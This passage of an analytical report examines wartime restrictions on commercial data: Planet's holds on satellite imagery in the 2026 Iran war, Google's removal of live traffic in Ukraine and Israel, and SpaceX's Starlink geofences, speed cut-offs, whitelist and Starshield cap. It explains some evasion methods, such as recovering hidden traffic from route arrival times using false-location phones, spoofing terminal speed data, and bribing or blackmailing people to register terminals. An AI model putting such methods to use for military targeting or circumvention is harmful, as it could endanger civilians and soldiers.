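For finer detail, reporters bought from European, South American and Asian operators, often through resale websites. The magazine *New Lines* used Airbus pictures, alongside weather-satellite data on the smoke plumes, to investigate Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran. Airbus charged a few hundred dollars for an image, which is affordable for one picture of a known place, but searching a country every day for things nobody has reported yet would cost far more. Planet's competitors could take equally sharp pictures, but they took them less often. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, said researchers were short of "cadence and revisit rate rather than quality".

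European suppliers were also subject to government restrictions. Libnanews' *Images satellites* (2026) reports that the EU confirmed in November that it restricted some of its own satellite images, and that an investigation documented a 24-hour delay in images of Gaza and the West Bank.

### Whether Iran needed American images

CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American company, though they may have done so without leaving a trace by buying through an intermediary. But Iran had other sources. The *Financial Times* found that a Chinese company had built and launched a satellite that Iran acquired in 2024. Several news outlets reported that Iran was getting images from China and targeting data from Russia. MizarVision, another Chinese company, published pictures of American military activity during the war. On 8 May the United States imposed sanctions on three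 Chinese firms for supplying Iran with satellite images.

Iran itself provided the best evidence of what it could see, releasing satellite images of more than a hundred strikes on sites used by the United States and its partners. *The Washington Post* compared them with the latest high-resolution images it could get from Planet and with newer, lower-resolution ones from Copernicus, and concluded that Iran's images were genuine. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that the Iranians had "quite good targeting of their own".

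Most American bases in the Gulf are also large, old and well known, so an attacker can find their runways without recent satellite images. Recent images help locate things that move, such as parked aircraft, ships and mobile radars. Planet's daily coverage could have helped Iran find these, because a single Iranian satellite passes over any one spot much less often. The 96-hour delay would have removed most of that advantage, and the 14-day delay nearly all of it.

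This is the main point of dispute over the April hold. Lair told CJR, "A two-week delay solves the targeting problem," but he was not sure that an indefinite hold did. Hvylya, citing *The Economist*, reports that his colleague Jeffrey Lewis defended longer delays. Lewis argued that the usual delay of a day or two suited brief exchanges of fire, but Iran was now firing repeated waves of missiles over many weeks, so even an old picture could show Iranian officers whether last month's attack had destroyed a radar, and so whether to attack it again.

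The argument has some force for Planet's images of bases, but much less for its images of Iran, which Planet left out of its first restriction and later withheld. Iranian officers could learn what American bombs did in Iran without an American satellite, though the images could have shown them which of their hidden launchers were visible from above. Iran could also already check the results of its own strikes, as its published pictures proved, so the indefinite hold at most denied it another way to check them.

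### Protecting troops or hiding damage

Critics suspected another motive from the start. Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, said the hold would make American and Israeli bombing much harder to monitor, "which seems to be the point", according to Common Dreams. Bill Greer, who used to work for Maxar and co-founded Common Space, a non-profit satellite project, told CJR that he would like to believe the purpose was to protect troops but did not. Lair guessed that officials were reacting to embarrassing discoveries, such as the deaths of the schoolgirls and the American soldiers.

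According to The Space Review, Iran targeted missile-defence radars in the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, and destroyed satellite communication terminals at the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet in Bahrain. The *Post* eventually counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than the government had acknowledged. Ten of the structures appeared in older Planet images but not in the Iranian release. The hold slowed this count and made it less precise, but did not prevent it. It also left American reporters dependent on Iranian propaganda for pictures of their own country's bases.

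No document or witness has shown that officials meant to conceal the damage from the public. The restriction would look the same whatever their motive, because keeping a picture of a wrecked radar from an Iranian missile crew also means keeping it from the American public. The May sanctions on Chinese firms suggest that at least part of the government believed satellite images were helping Iran.

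Still, the April hold went well beyond what the security argument supports. It covered Gaza and Lebanon, where the United States did not officially station troops. It had no end date except the end of the conflict, and it applied retroactively to images that buyers could already have obtained. A formal shutter-control order of that size would have been hard to reconcile with the 2020 promise to restrict the smallest area for the shortest time, but the government only made a request, so it did not have to justify the hold under that promise.

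The hold may affect American companies even after it ends. Before the war they had a near-monopoly on much of the sharpest imagery on the open market, and The National (2026) argues that the conflict exposed the limits of that dominance. Greer's Common Space wants to launch a satellite for aid workers and journalists from a country outside American control, but it still has to raise the money. Рудич mentions independent groups preparing to launch their own satellites in 2028.

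Meanwhile, the House Intelligence Committee asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to draw up a plan for regulating commercial satellite companies, especially those that supply the government. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the government's Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily provide pictures of the same areas.

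## Live traffic maps in Ukraine, Israel and Gaza

A live traffic map shows only how fast traffic is moving, but it is current and free to anyone with a phone. A satellite picture of a road is usually hours old by the time a buyer sees it. Google hid live traffic in Ukraine in February 2022 and in Israel and Gaza in October 2023, and left the rest of its maps working.

### How phones become coloured roads

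Android phones, and iPhones running Google Maps, regularly send Google their positions. If two positions are 25 metres and ten seconds apart, the phone is moving at 9 kilometres per hour. Google matches the positions to a road and combines the speeds of all the phones on that stretch. According to Inverse, when many phones move more slowly than usual, the map marks the road as congested, on a colour scale from green to dark red. Google uses similar data to show how busy a shop or restaurant is. Waze, a navigation app that began in Israel and that Google bought in 2013, adds reports that drivers type in.

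An army column can turn a road red on a live traffic map even if no soldier is carrying a phone. If tanks move at 30 kilometres per hour on a road where cars usually do 90, the cars stuck behind them slow to 30, and any cars that soldiers stop at a roadblock do not move. Those drivers' phones send the slow speeds to the map, which shows a jam. A crash would produce the same red line, so a viewer needs some other reason to suspect an army.

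### The jam outside Belgorod

*The day Middlebury graduate students detected the start of the Russia-Ukraine war* (White, 2022) is a first-hand account from the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California. On 22 February 2022, a student there spotted a Russian armoured unit in a radar satellite image of the area around Belgorod, a Russian city near the Ukrainian border. The unit was lined up just off the highway and was not setting up camp. White then found a TikTok video of the same unit.

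The next afternoon another student, John Ford, opened Google Maps to see whether the army might be disrupting traffic. A little after 5 p.m. in California, he found a jam exactly where the unit had been. Their professor, Jeffrey Lewis, tweeted, "Someone's on the move," and the group watched the red line on the map advance towards the border. Four years later, Lewis defended Planet's long delays on images of the Iran war.

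Accounts differ on how much warning this gave. White remembers President Putin announcing the "special military operation" about an hour later, while Reuters wrote of "hours". VICE's *Google Maps Live Traffic Showed the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* wrongly puts the announcement hours before the jam. Lewis's tweet put the jam at 3:15 a.m., which must be Ukrainian time, since 5:15 p.m. in California was 4:15 a.m. in Belgorod. Putin's speech aired shortly before 6 a.m. Moscow time, so the warning was a little over an hour and a half.

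Lewis told VICE that the phones almost certainly belonged to ordinary people who could not get onto the road, not to soldiers. He stressed that the jam meant something only because his team already knew from a radar image that "a giant Russian armored unit" was sitting there. The traffic map then showed when the unit left.

On 26 February, another analyst used traffic data and reports from the ground to suggest that Russian troops were pushing down Peremohy Avenue, a main road into Kyiv. BGR's *Google Maps Live Traffic Data Was Disabled To Protect Ukraine Citizens* supposes that most of that data came from soldiers' phones, because the city was under curfew. This is a guess, since ambulance crews and Ukrainian troops were also out at night carrying phones.

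### What Google hid in Ukraine

On Sunday 27 February, three days into the invasion, Google confirmed that it had switched off Google Maps' traffic layer and live information on how busy places were in Ukraine. It did so "globally" (Culliford, 2022, *Google temporarily disables Google Maps live traffic data in Ukraine*), so nobody anywhere could see Ukraine's traffic. Google restricted the data by the place on the map rather than by the user's location, which made sense because a Russian officer could look at Kyiv's roads from Moscow.

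Turning off live traffic data in Ukraine would not have hidden the Belgorod traffic jam, which was on a Russian road. Google was protecting Ukrainians, so it had no reason to hide Russian traffic, and researchers could keep watching the Russian side of the border.

Google (2022) said in a statement on 1 March that it had consulted local authorities and that the change was meant to protect "the safety of local communities and their citizens". A later Israeli report, CTech's *Waze and Google maps disable real-time traffic reports in Israel*, says that Google complied with Ukrainian requests and credits this to Reuters. But the Reuters story by Culliford, like Google's statement, mentions only consultation. Ukrainian officials evidently approved of the change, but it is less certain that they proposed it.

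Drivers using turn-by-turn navigation still got directions based on live traffic. PhoneArena's *Google Maps traffic triples in Ukraine* wrongly reported that Google had disabled the whole app. That would have done serious harm then because, as the headline indicates, use of the app in Ukraine had tripled as people looked for ways to reach Poland.

### Israel and Gaza, October 2023

Google also restricted live traffic data in Israel about two weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, when the Israeli army was preparing to invade Gaza. Google Maps stopped showing live traffic across the country. Waze hid other drivers, jams and alerts only in some areas and kept working normally in Tel Aviv, according to 9to5Google's *Google Maps and Waze have shut down traffic data in Israel*. A pop-up in Waze gave "the security situation" as the reason.

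Bloomberg reported that the Israeli military asked for the change, and 9to5Google reported that Google confirmed this. Google's statement to reporters does not mention the army and cites "consideration for the safety of local communities", much as in Ukraine.

Apple's part is less well documented. The Israeli technology site GeekTime reported that Apple Maps had also dropped live traffic, but Apple did not answer Gizmodo's inquiry for *Google Maps Disables Live Traffic Data in Israel and Gaza*. Government Technology's *Why have Apple and Google disabled map features in Israel and Gaza?* reports that Apple, Google and Waze all acted at the army's request. Both publications list Gaza among the affected areas, although Google did not clarify whether it was when Morris (2023) asked for *Google Maps, Waze disable live traffic data in Israel*.

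The change was meant to protect civilians as well as hide troops. Hamas was firing rockets at Israeli towns, and a map of crowded roads and busy shops could show where a rocket would kill the most people. CTech found the reasoning clear but the timing odd, since the danger from rockets had existed from the first day. The delay suggests that the coming ground invasion mattered more, because columns of tanks would soon be on the roads near Gaza.

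### What the directions could still reveal

In both wars, Google kept using live traffic to choose routes and estimate arrival times. Anyone can therefore recover some of the hidden traffic information by requesting well-chosen routes and checking the estimated arrival times.

If the app gives 26 minutes for a 10-kilometre road that normally takes 8, something is holding up traffic. The user can find where by checking the time for each 2-kilometre stretch. If four stretches take the usual 1.6 minutes and one takes 19.6, traffic there is moving at about 6 kilometres per hour. If there is a quicker way round, the app will suggest it, and the detour is another clue.

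Doing this for a whole country takes more work, because checking 10,000 kilometres of main road in both directions, in 2-kilometre pieces, means sending 10,000 requests per snapshot. A simple program could send them, but Google could notice the pattern and block it. Culliford reports that live traffic remained available to drivers "in the area", which may mean that Google also checked where the user was. If so, a person abroad would need a helper inside the country or a phone that reports a false location, and neither is hard for an army to arrange.

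Nobody seems to have published a test of this on Ukrainian or Israeli roads, so it is unclear how much an outsider could have learned. The switch-off probably worked best against someone browsing the map for anything unusual. It would have been much less effective against someone like Lewis's students, who knew which road to watch and would have needed only a request or two every few minutes.

### What it was worth to the armies

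There appears to be no study of whether hiding live traffic protected any troops, and no confirmed case of Russia or Hamas using the feature before Google hid it. CTech notes that some Ukrainian fears about Russia using Google Maps to mark targets proved false. The best evidence that the data was dangerous is the Belgorod traffic jam, which American students used to spot the invading Russian forces.

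Lewis told VICE that it would be "maybe less cool if the Russians were able to do something similar", such as spotting a Ukrainian offensive. BGR doubts that the traffic data mattered much, because the armies probably had better information from satellites and drones.

That is mostly right for Russia, but a traffic map covers a whole country at once and updates continuously. A satellite passes over and moves on, and a small drone sees only the area around it. An analyst can use the map to decide where to send the drone. The map is hard to interpret in a war, though. Hundreds of thousands of people drove out of Ukrainian cities in the days after the invasion, so there were jams everywhere, and few of them had anything to do with tanks. The map would have been most useful at night, under curfew, when almost any jam was suspicious.

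Hamas had small drones but no satellites of its own, so Google's map would have added more to what it knew. Israel had publicly called up reservists, and an invasion was widely expected. But the hour and the route were still secret, and a sudden traffic jam near the Gaza border might have given Hamas some warning of both. The army therefore had a sensible reason to ask, even if the benefit was small.

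### The cost to people choosing a road

A family leaving a city under attack can still ask the app for the fastest route to the border. But without the coloured traffic map, they cannot see at a glance which border crossing has the longest queue, or whether the roads out of town are so full that it would be better to wait until night. They have to check each crossing separately. This is more a nuisance than a disaster, but it affects people who are frightened and short of time.

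The app may also direct drivers to a dangerous road, because it looks for the shortest travel time and in a war a road may be empty because of shelling. A driver who can see heavy traffic on one highway and none on a parallel road might wonder why, but a driver with only directions sees just a recommendation to take the empty road. Nobody seems to have recorded how often this happened or whether anyone was hurt.

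In Gaza, the missing traffic layer was probably one of people's smallest problems. Ten days before the reports of the switch-off, Israel had told more than a million people in the north to move south, and they had only two main roads to choose from. Power and phone service were also failing, and map apps are not much use without them.

Google could have withheld more than it did, and each further step would have cost drivers something.

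| What the provider withholds | What drivers still have | What an observer can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| The coloured roads and busyness information (Google's choice) | Routes and arrival times based on live traffic | The speed on any road the observer thinks to ask about |
| Live data in routes as well | Routes based on usual traffic for the hour | Almost nothing about traffic today |
| The whole app | Paper maps, saved maps and other companies' apps | Nothing from this provider |

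Basing routes on usual traffic would have stopped arrival times from revealing live conditions. But the usual traffic on a February weekend can't predict conditions on a road with thousands of refugees on it, so the app would have sent more cars into the worst jams. Shutting the app down would have been even worse for drivers and added little protection. Google's choice seems reasonable, since the danger was uncertain and people clearly needed directions.

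Hiding traffic only near the fighting, as Waze did, lets more drivers keep live traffic data. It also shows roughly which area the army cares about, though that was already publicly known in October 2023.

### Whether live traffic returned

Google called both measures temporary. Google's *Navigation Connect country and region coverage*, a list for app developers last updated on 1 September 2026, still shows the traffic layer as unavailable in Ukraine, Israel and Palestine, although driving directions work well in all three. Google's general coverage list had the same gaps by February 2025.

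A gap in these lists does not prove that Google withdrew the feature, because places such as Nepal also have gaps and may never have had it. Israel did have the feature, which *Live traffic information for 13 European countries* (Google, 2011) announced there and in twelve other countries. Israel is the only one of the thirteen where it is now missing from the list.

Yet live traffic may be back in the apps that Israelis use. In *Maps Live Traffic Information Missing in Israel* (2025), a user of Apple's support forum wrote that Google Maps and Waze had restored it about a year earlier and that only Apple Maps still lacked it. This is one person's post, and its dates are imprecise, since it puts the 2023 switch-off more than two years earlier when it was only about 18 months. But someone who drives in Israel would know whether an app showed live traffic. The post and the lists can both be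 right, because the lists cover tools that Google offers to other companies, which may differ from its own apps. There is no such report for Ukraine, so live traffic has probably been off there for more than four and a half years.

If the post is right, Apple kept its limit for at least a year longer than Google did. The user complained that the limit made Apple Maps "practically unusable". Like the limit on Planet's images, Apple's limit was based on a request, so there was no formal order to expire.

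There seem to be no reports of companies hiding live traffic because of the 2026 Iran war. In September Google listed the feature as available in Iran, Lebanon and the Gulf states, though that list would not show a brief switch-off in March. Drivers in the United Arab Emirates had trouble with Google Maps and Waze in March, but *GPS disruptions in UAE?* (Khaleej Times, 2026) attributes this to interference with satellite signals, which made some users appear far from their real location. Such interference can also make the traffic map wrong, because a phone with the wrong position reports its speed on the wrong road.

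## Starlink in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Google could hide live traffic data from everyone in Ukraine without much harm to the Ukrainian army. SpaceX, the American company that runs Starlink, could not switch off its satellite internet service in the same way, because Ukraine's army relied on it for much of its communication. By 2024 Russian units on the same battlefield were using it too, so SpaceX and the Ukrainian government needed a rule that would disconnect Russian units without disconnecting Ukrainian ones.

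### Why both armies came to depend on it

A Starlink terminal is a flat antenna, small enough to carry in a backpack, that communicates with satellites about 550 kilometres up. It needs electricity and a view of the sky, but no cables or phone masts. The first terminals reached Ukraine on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began. Kuragina (2026), in *Tethered to Starlink*, puts the number of terminals in Ukraine at about 200,000 by autumn 2025, only half of them obtained through official channels. Ukrainian units use them to share intelligence, watch live drone video and direct artillery. One gunner said that with a live drone feed his unit could open fire within three to five minutes.

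The low orbit matters most for flying drones. Older communications satellites sit about 35,800 kilometres above the equator. A drone's video has to go up to the satellite and down to the pilot, and the pilot's command has to make the same trip back:

4 × 35,800 km ÷ 300,000 km per second ≈ 0.48 seconds

A signal and its reply take about half a second to travel through a geostationary satellite. In that time, a drone flying at 150 kilometres per hour covers 20 metres, which is enough to miss a truck. Through a Starlink satellite at 550 kilometres, the same trip takes about seven thousandths of a second. Real connections are slower because the signal also passes through ground stations and computers, but they are fast enough to steer a drone.

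A satellite link also lets a pilot control a drone beyond the horizon. Without one, a pilot with a 10-metre mast loses contact with a drone flying at 50 metres after about 42 kilometres, according to the line-of-sight formula that Raymaker and colleagues apply to jammers. With Starlink, the drone can go as far as its fuel or battery allows, and jammers on the ground have trouble drowning out a signal that arrives from above.

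### How SpaceX can limit a terminal

SpaceX can limit Starlink service by place, because its network divides the ground into cells roughly 20 kilometres across and the company chooses which cells get a connection. It can also cut off any terminal that moves too fast, and it can restrict individual terminals, since each has its own number and belongs to an account.

Starlink once enforced a speed limit of about 40 kilometres per hour using the speed that the terminal reported. According to the drone news site DroneXL, Russian engineers got around it by adding a circuit board that gave the terminal false data. The limit introduced in 2026 uses the satellites' own measurements, which are much harder to fake.

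### The limits of 2022 and 2023

In September 2022, unmanned Ukrainian boats carrying explosives lost their Starlink connection on the way to the Russian fleet in Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on. He said Ukrainian officials had urgently asked him to extend it to Sevastopol, the fleet's base, and he had refused because SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. He later added that American sanctions barred the company from serving Crimea without government approval. Isaacson accepted the correction. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to President Zelensky, responded that the ships Musk had spared went on to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities.

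Some accounts still follow the first version, including The Insider's *No connection*, which says the service was "turned off" for the boats, and Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?*, which calls it sabotage. Refusing to extend a service is easier to defend than withdrawing one that soldiers rely on. In either version, though, the head of a private company decided whether a Ukrainian attack could go ahead.

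The Kherson case is more serious because the service there was already working. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered an engineer to cut coverage in areas including the Kherson region during Ukraine's counteroffensive in late September 2022, and that at least a hundred terminals lost service. Its sources said he feared that Russia would respond to a Ukrainian success with nuclear weapons. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying which parts were wrong. A few months before the report, Musk had written that Starlink would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine.

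Ukrainian soldiers complained of sudden outages that autumn. But a geofence meant to keep Russian troops offline would also have cut off Ukrainians who advanced faster than SpaceX redrew it, so the complaints are not enough to establish whether Musk gave the order.

In February 2023 SpaceX publicly acknowledged a further limit. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, said it was restricting the use of Starlink to control attack drones, for which it had not designed the commercial service. Podolyak said companies had to decide whether they were on Ukraine's side or Russia's. The restriction did not stop this use for long, and Ukrainian units later built terminals into heavy bomber drones that they controlled from up to about 60 kilometres away.

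SpaceX also offers Starshield, a government version of Starlink, mainly through contracts with the Pentagon. Kuragina reports that by December 2024 these contracts covered about 3,000 terminals in Ukraine. In principle, Starshield moved the decision about military use from the company to the US government.

### How Russian units got terminals

Starlink is not sold in Russia and does not work there, but Russian soldiers in occupied Ukraine had terminals by 2024. Lapaiev (2026), in *Ukraine Responds to Russia's Starlink Use*, describes a trade in terminals through the Middle East and Central Asia. Dealers activated them through accounts registered outside Russia and imported batches under false customs declarations. Russian troops also captured some from Ukrainian units. In May 2024 the Pentagon said it had worked with SpaceX to counter Russian use of Starlink, but Russian troops had terminals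 at the front again within about six months.

A geofence could not stop Russian forces from using smuggled terminals, because the terminals were in Ukraine, where SpaceX wanted the service to work. Switching off service across all Russian-held land would have disconnected Ukrainian drones flying above it and any Ukrainian troops who advanced into it. It also would not have stopped Russian drones, which needed the connection over Ukrainian-held territory and whose pilots could work from far away over the ordinary internet. Small groups from the two armies were often mixed together along the front, so no boundary could have cleanly separated them.

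Russian use of Starlink went from a nuisance to an emergency when Russian units began mounting terminals on drones. They started in late 2025 with the Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood, and added the larger BM-35 in January 2026. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes how these drones hit vehicles up to 100 kilometres behind the lines on the E-50 highway, one of the main supply roads to the eastern front.

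On 27 January drones struck a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. Most accounts describe this attack as the trigger for what followed, but it may not have involved Starlink. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, thought the drones had probably used a mesh network, in which they relay signals to one another, and only possibly Starlink.

### The speed cut-off and the whitelist

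On 31 January, terminals in Ukraine began disconnecting when they moved too fast and showed users a message to slow down. Lapaiev gives the limit as 75 kilometres per hour, DroneXL as 75 to 90, and The Insider as 90. The Institute for the Study of War dates the measure to 1 February, the day Musk confirmed that it was working.

The whitelist followed within days. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, announced on 2 February that only registered terminals would keep working in Ukraine. According to DroneXL, Russian Telegram channels began reporting mass failures on the evening of 4 February, and the next day Fedorov said Russian terminals had been blocked. The Institute for the Study of War's summary dates this block to 1 February as well, which is at least three days too early.

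The speed limit exploited a difference in speed between the two armies' drones. A BM-35 flies at 150 to 200 kilometres per hour, at least twice the lower threshold, while most small Ukrainian attack drones fly below the limit. Russian pilots could not simply slow down, because a fixed-wing drone needs speed to stay in the air. A drone designed to fly at 75 kilometres per hour would take 80 minutes to cover 100 kilometres, instead of 30 to 40, which would give air defences far longer to find it.

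Every available rule still made mistakes in both directions.

| Rule | Ukrainians it wrongly blocks | Russians it wrongly lets through |
|---|---|---|
| No service over Russian-held land | Drones over that land and troops advancing into it | Drones over Ukrainian-held land |
| Cut-off above about 75 km/h | Fast strike drones, or a terminal on the roof of an ambulance on a highway | Command posts, trenches, ground robots, and reconnaissance drones that fly at 40 to 60 km/h |
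| Whitelist | Anyone who has not registered yet | Terminals registered by paid or blackmailed Ukrainians, and captured ones that nobody has reported |

The speed limit and the whitelist compensated for each other's errors. The whitelist cut off the stationary Russian terminals that the speed limit missed. Ukrainian brigades could have the speed limit lifted for terminals they had registered. A Russian unit that got a terminal onto the whitelist still could not have used it on a fast drone without also getting that exemption.

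Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) gives a different explanation for the exemption, which is that Ukrainian terminals kept working because they had access to Starshield. Only a few thousand terminals had that access, so this explanation probably applies to fast drones rather than ordinary terminals.

### What happened at the front

The most quoted figures come from the Ukrainian General Staff, as relayed by The Insider. The General Staff recorded 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February, an apparent overnight fall of at least 40 per cent.

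Those figures are poor evidence that the whitelist reduced attacks. Russian forces averaged about 180 attacks a day over January and February, so 1 February was an unusually violent day and the week after it was ordinary. The fall in attacks also began two days before the Russian terminals lost service. Only the speed limit was in force on 2 February, and it did not affect terminals in dugouts.

Another common claim is that Russian drone attacks near the front became 20 to 40 per cent less effective. The summary of Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIV* states this as a general finding, but the main text attributes it to one Ukrainian commander who spoke to *The Independent*. It is unclear what the commander measured.

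By Welsch's own count, however, Russia launched 181 long-range drones a night in February, up 27 per cent from 143 in January. This does not contradict the commander, since most of these drones fly pre-set routes to cities and power stations and do not need a live connection, but it does show that the block did little to reduce that part of the air war. Fewer of the drones got through, 658 compared with 751, but Welsch credits Ukraine's new interceptor drones with much of the improvement in air defence.

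The Institute for the Study of War used a different method, matching published videos to locations and reading statements from both sides. Rubikon, Russia's leading drone unit, had been publishing videos of strikes at named places far behind the front. After 4 February it gave no detailed locations. The Insider found that Rubikon had posted no strikes deep in the Ukrainian rear since the start of the month. Rubikon had little reason to hide these strikes if they were continuing, because it had just been advertising them, though it might have become more secretive. Ukrainian soldiers also reported that Molniya drones had disappeared from the supply roads in the Dnipropetrovsk region.

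The institute concluded that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to strike supply lines at long range, but was unlikely to stop attacks closer to the front, where Russian units had glide bombs and drones controlled through fibre-optic cable. On 17 February a spokesman for Ukraine's southern forces said that small-drone attacks had fallen in the Zaporizhzhia region while glide-bomb strikes had increased.

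Russian complaints are some of the best evidence that the whitelist disrupted troops on the ground, because the people making them supported the war. The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* quotes a Moscow politician who described "a hellish mess". The war correspondent Alexander Sladkov wrote that control at the front had gone back to how it was in 2022. A deputy defence minister said drone units had not suffered, and pro-war bloggers mocked the claim. Ukrainian reports of a "catastrophe" are less reliable, as is a story about a Russian assault group killed by its own side, which The War Zone could not verify.

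The cause of Ukraine's advance in the south that month is harder to establish. One estimate was that Ukraine recaptured more than 200 square kilometres in under a week, while a more conservative estimate for the area south of Zaporizhzhia was 49. NATO officials linked the gains directly to the block. But Ukraine had also moved large forces to the area, and it may have timed its attack to coincide with the failure of Russian communications.

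Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, expected "inconvenience and inefficiency, but not the collapse of command systems". The article also points to the slowing of Telegram, which Russian units used to share coordinates and drone video, as another possible cause of disruption. Russia's internet regulator began the slowdown on 10 February, too late to explain the failures of 5 February, and the authorities agreed to postpone it in the war zone. Even so, it makes it harder to tell how much of the disruption later in February came from the loss of Starlink.

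### How Russia tried to get its connection back

Russian units first tried to get their terminals onto the whitelist by paying Ukrainians to register them in their own names. Ukrainian officials said that Russians were also blackmailing the families of prisoners of war into registering terminals. One Russian channel claimed to know of 200 successful registrations. Ukrainian hackers set up fake registration services on Telegram, which collected the locations of 2,420 Russian terminals, almost $6,000 in fees, and the names of 31 Ukrainians who were willing to help. If the figures of 200 and 2,420 are roughly right, there was less than one successful registration for every ten terminals the hackers located, and those were probably only part of the total.

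The substitutes for Starlink were much worse. Russian troops went back to radios, field telephones and fibre-optic cable, and set up chains of Wi-Fi antennas, which Ukrainian drones attacked. Volunteers raised money for dishes that use the Yamal satellites of the state gas company Gazprom. The satellites' high orbit makes drone control difficult, and the dishes are large enough to give away a command post. Soldiers complained that the wind knocked the dishes out of alignment and that 50 gigabytes of data cost 6,000 roubles.

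Russian drones had other ways to stay connected. Russia continued to use mesh networks, and flew larger "mothership" drones that carried small ones deeper into Ukraine and relayed their signals. Some drones used Ukrainian SIM cards to connect through the local phone network. Russia has shut down its own mobile internet during Ukrainian attacks to keep Ukrainian drones from doing the same.

Russia also began testing Barrage-1, a communications system carried by high-altitude balloons, and sped up discussions of Rassvet, a planned network of low-orbit satellites. A Ukrainian drone commander told the BBC that Russia would need about six months to find an alternative to Starlink. Welsch cites an estimate of one or two months for a partial replacement and three to five years for an equivalent one.

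The longer estimate looks more accurate for satellites. Rassvet had six test satellites in orbit in early 2026 and was already behind schedule. In late October, *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off* (Katola, 2026) still described it as under construction. Ukraine had named 49 Russian and Belarusian companies working on it, 23 of which faced no sanctions from Ukraine's allies. Russia could still finish Rassvet, and the block gave it a strong reason to do so.

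### The cost to Ukrainian users

Ukraine had to ask the owners of about 200,000 Starlink terminals to register them so that it could cut off a few thousand Russian ones, or perhaps more. Soldiers submitted their terminal numbers through DELTA, the army's battle-management software, while civilians and companies registered on a government website or at a public service centre. Officials updated the list of registered terminals once a day, so even someone who had registered correctly might be offline for a day or more.

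Many soldiers had avoided registering terminals they had bought themselves or received from volunteers, because they feared that commanders would confiscate them. "Half the stuff is off the books," one soldier told Euromaidan Press. Earlier attempts to list the terminals had failed for the same reason. When the whitelist took effect, some Ukrainian units lost their connection along with the Russians. Beskrestnov said these units had not promptly registered their private terminals.

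Nobody seems to have counted the units affected or recorded the consequences for them. Russian forces apparently did not take advantage of the gap, probably because their own situation was worse. Civilians in Ukrainian-held areas had a safe but tedious way to get back online. Ukrainians living under occupation probably had no safe way, because the whitelist also covered occupied territory and using a Ukrainian government service from there could be dangerous.

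### The cap on Ukraine's own drones

On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones that used Starshield began losing their connection in flight. Relations between Washington and Kyiv had just worsened over Ukraine's attacks on Russian refineries and an American deal to buy Russian diesel. Meduza reports that the speed limit was first 160 kilometres per hour, fell to 60 to 80 the next day, and then rose again. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes a Ukrainian defence official who gave 160 as the limit on 15 October.

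Some of Ukraine's fast drones had avoided February's speed limit because they used Starshield, but that now left them exposed to a limit on Starshield.

Oko Gora, a group that counts strikes from public sources, recorded 71 per cent fewer hits on Russian equipment on the first day of the limit than the previous month's daily average. One commander said that his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones that night, because slower drones are easier to shoot down. The 71 per cent figure covers a single day, and weather or a gap in published videos could explain some of the drop. But the drop came on the day the limit began, a match in timing that the February figures for combat engagements don't show.

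Accounts of who ordered the cap conflict:

| Source of the account | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Two US officials and a Western official, to Reuters | Someone in the White House |
| Ukrainian officials, on what Washington told them | The White House |
| A senior US official | Not President Trump, who "never" made such a request |
| Musk | The US military or the president, because the government owns and controls Starshield |
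| People familiar with the matter, in CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* | Musk |

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, pointed to Starshield's terms of service (Carter, 2026, *Hegseth points to Starshield 'terms of service' in Ukraine speed cap dispute*). Some of these accounts could be true together. An official may have asked for a limit without the president's knowledge, and Musk may have been glad to agree.

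Trump claimed that the cap had ended, but on 23 October defence officials told Euronews that it was still in place (*Starlink restrictions not lifted in Ukraine despite Trump's claims*, 2026). Kuragina reports that it ended the next day. On 12 November Zelensky announced that it had returned, and *Starshield speed restrictions return, hampering efforts to intercept Russian drones, Zelensky says* (Taradiuk, 2026) quotes him as saying that this was "helping the Russians kill more Ukrainians".

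The reinstated speed cap was 161 kilometres per hour (100 miles per hour). UNITED24 Media's *Starshield Speed Limits Hit All Russian-Occupied Ukraine, but Not Kyiv-Controlled Areas* reports that it applied to all occupied territory and nowhere else in the country. It particularly affected medium-range strike drones such as the FP-2, which can carry 200 kilograms of explosives. In *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, Myronyshena (2026) cites military sources who said some missions had suffered extremely high losses and commanders had cancelled others.

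By early December it was no clearer who was responsible. *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Musk said he had restricted only Starlink, while Kyiv said SpaceX had cited a technical issue. A technical fault is hard to believe, because it would not follow the boundary of Russian-occupied land.

### Who should hold the switch

Musk's defenders have a reasonable case for the early limits. SpaceX had supplied an internet service, not a weapon, and a company may decline to help with an attack it fears could start a nuclear war. SpaceX also has satellites to protect. After the whitelist took effect, the Russian television presenter Vladimir Solovyov called them legitimate targets and suggested a nuclear explosion in space.

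The objection is that nobody elected Musk, and that Ukraine could not plan an operation around limits it might discover only when its boats stopped. Judging the risk of escalation is also a job for governments, which have intelligence services and diplomats. In January 2026, SpaceX helped Ukraine by putting a working limit in place within days of a minister's complaint, but it could decide against Ukraine just as quickly.

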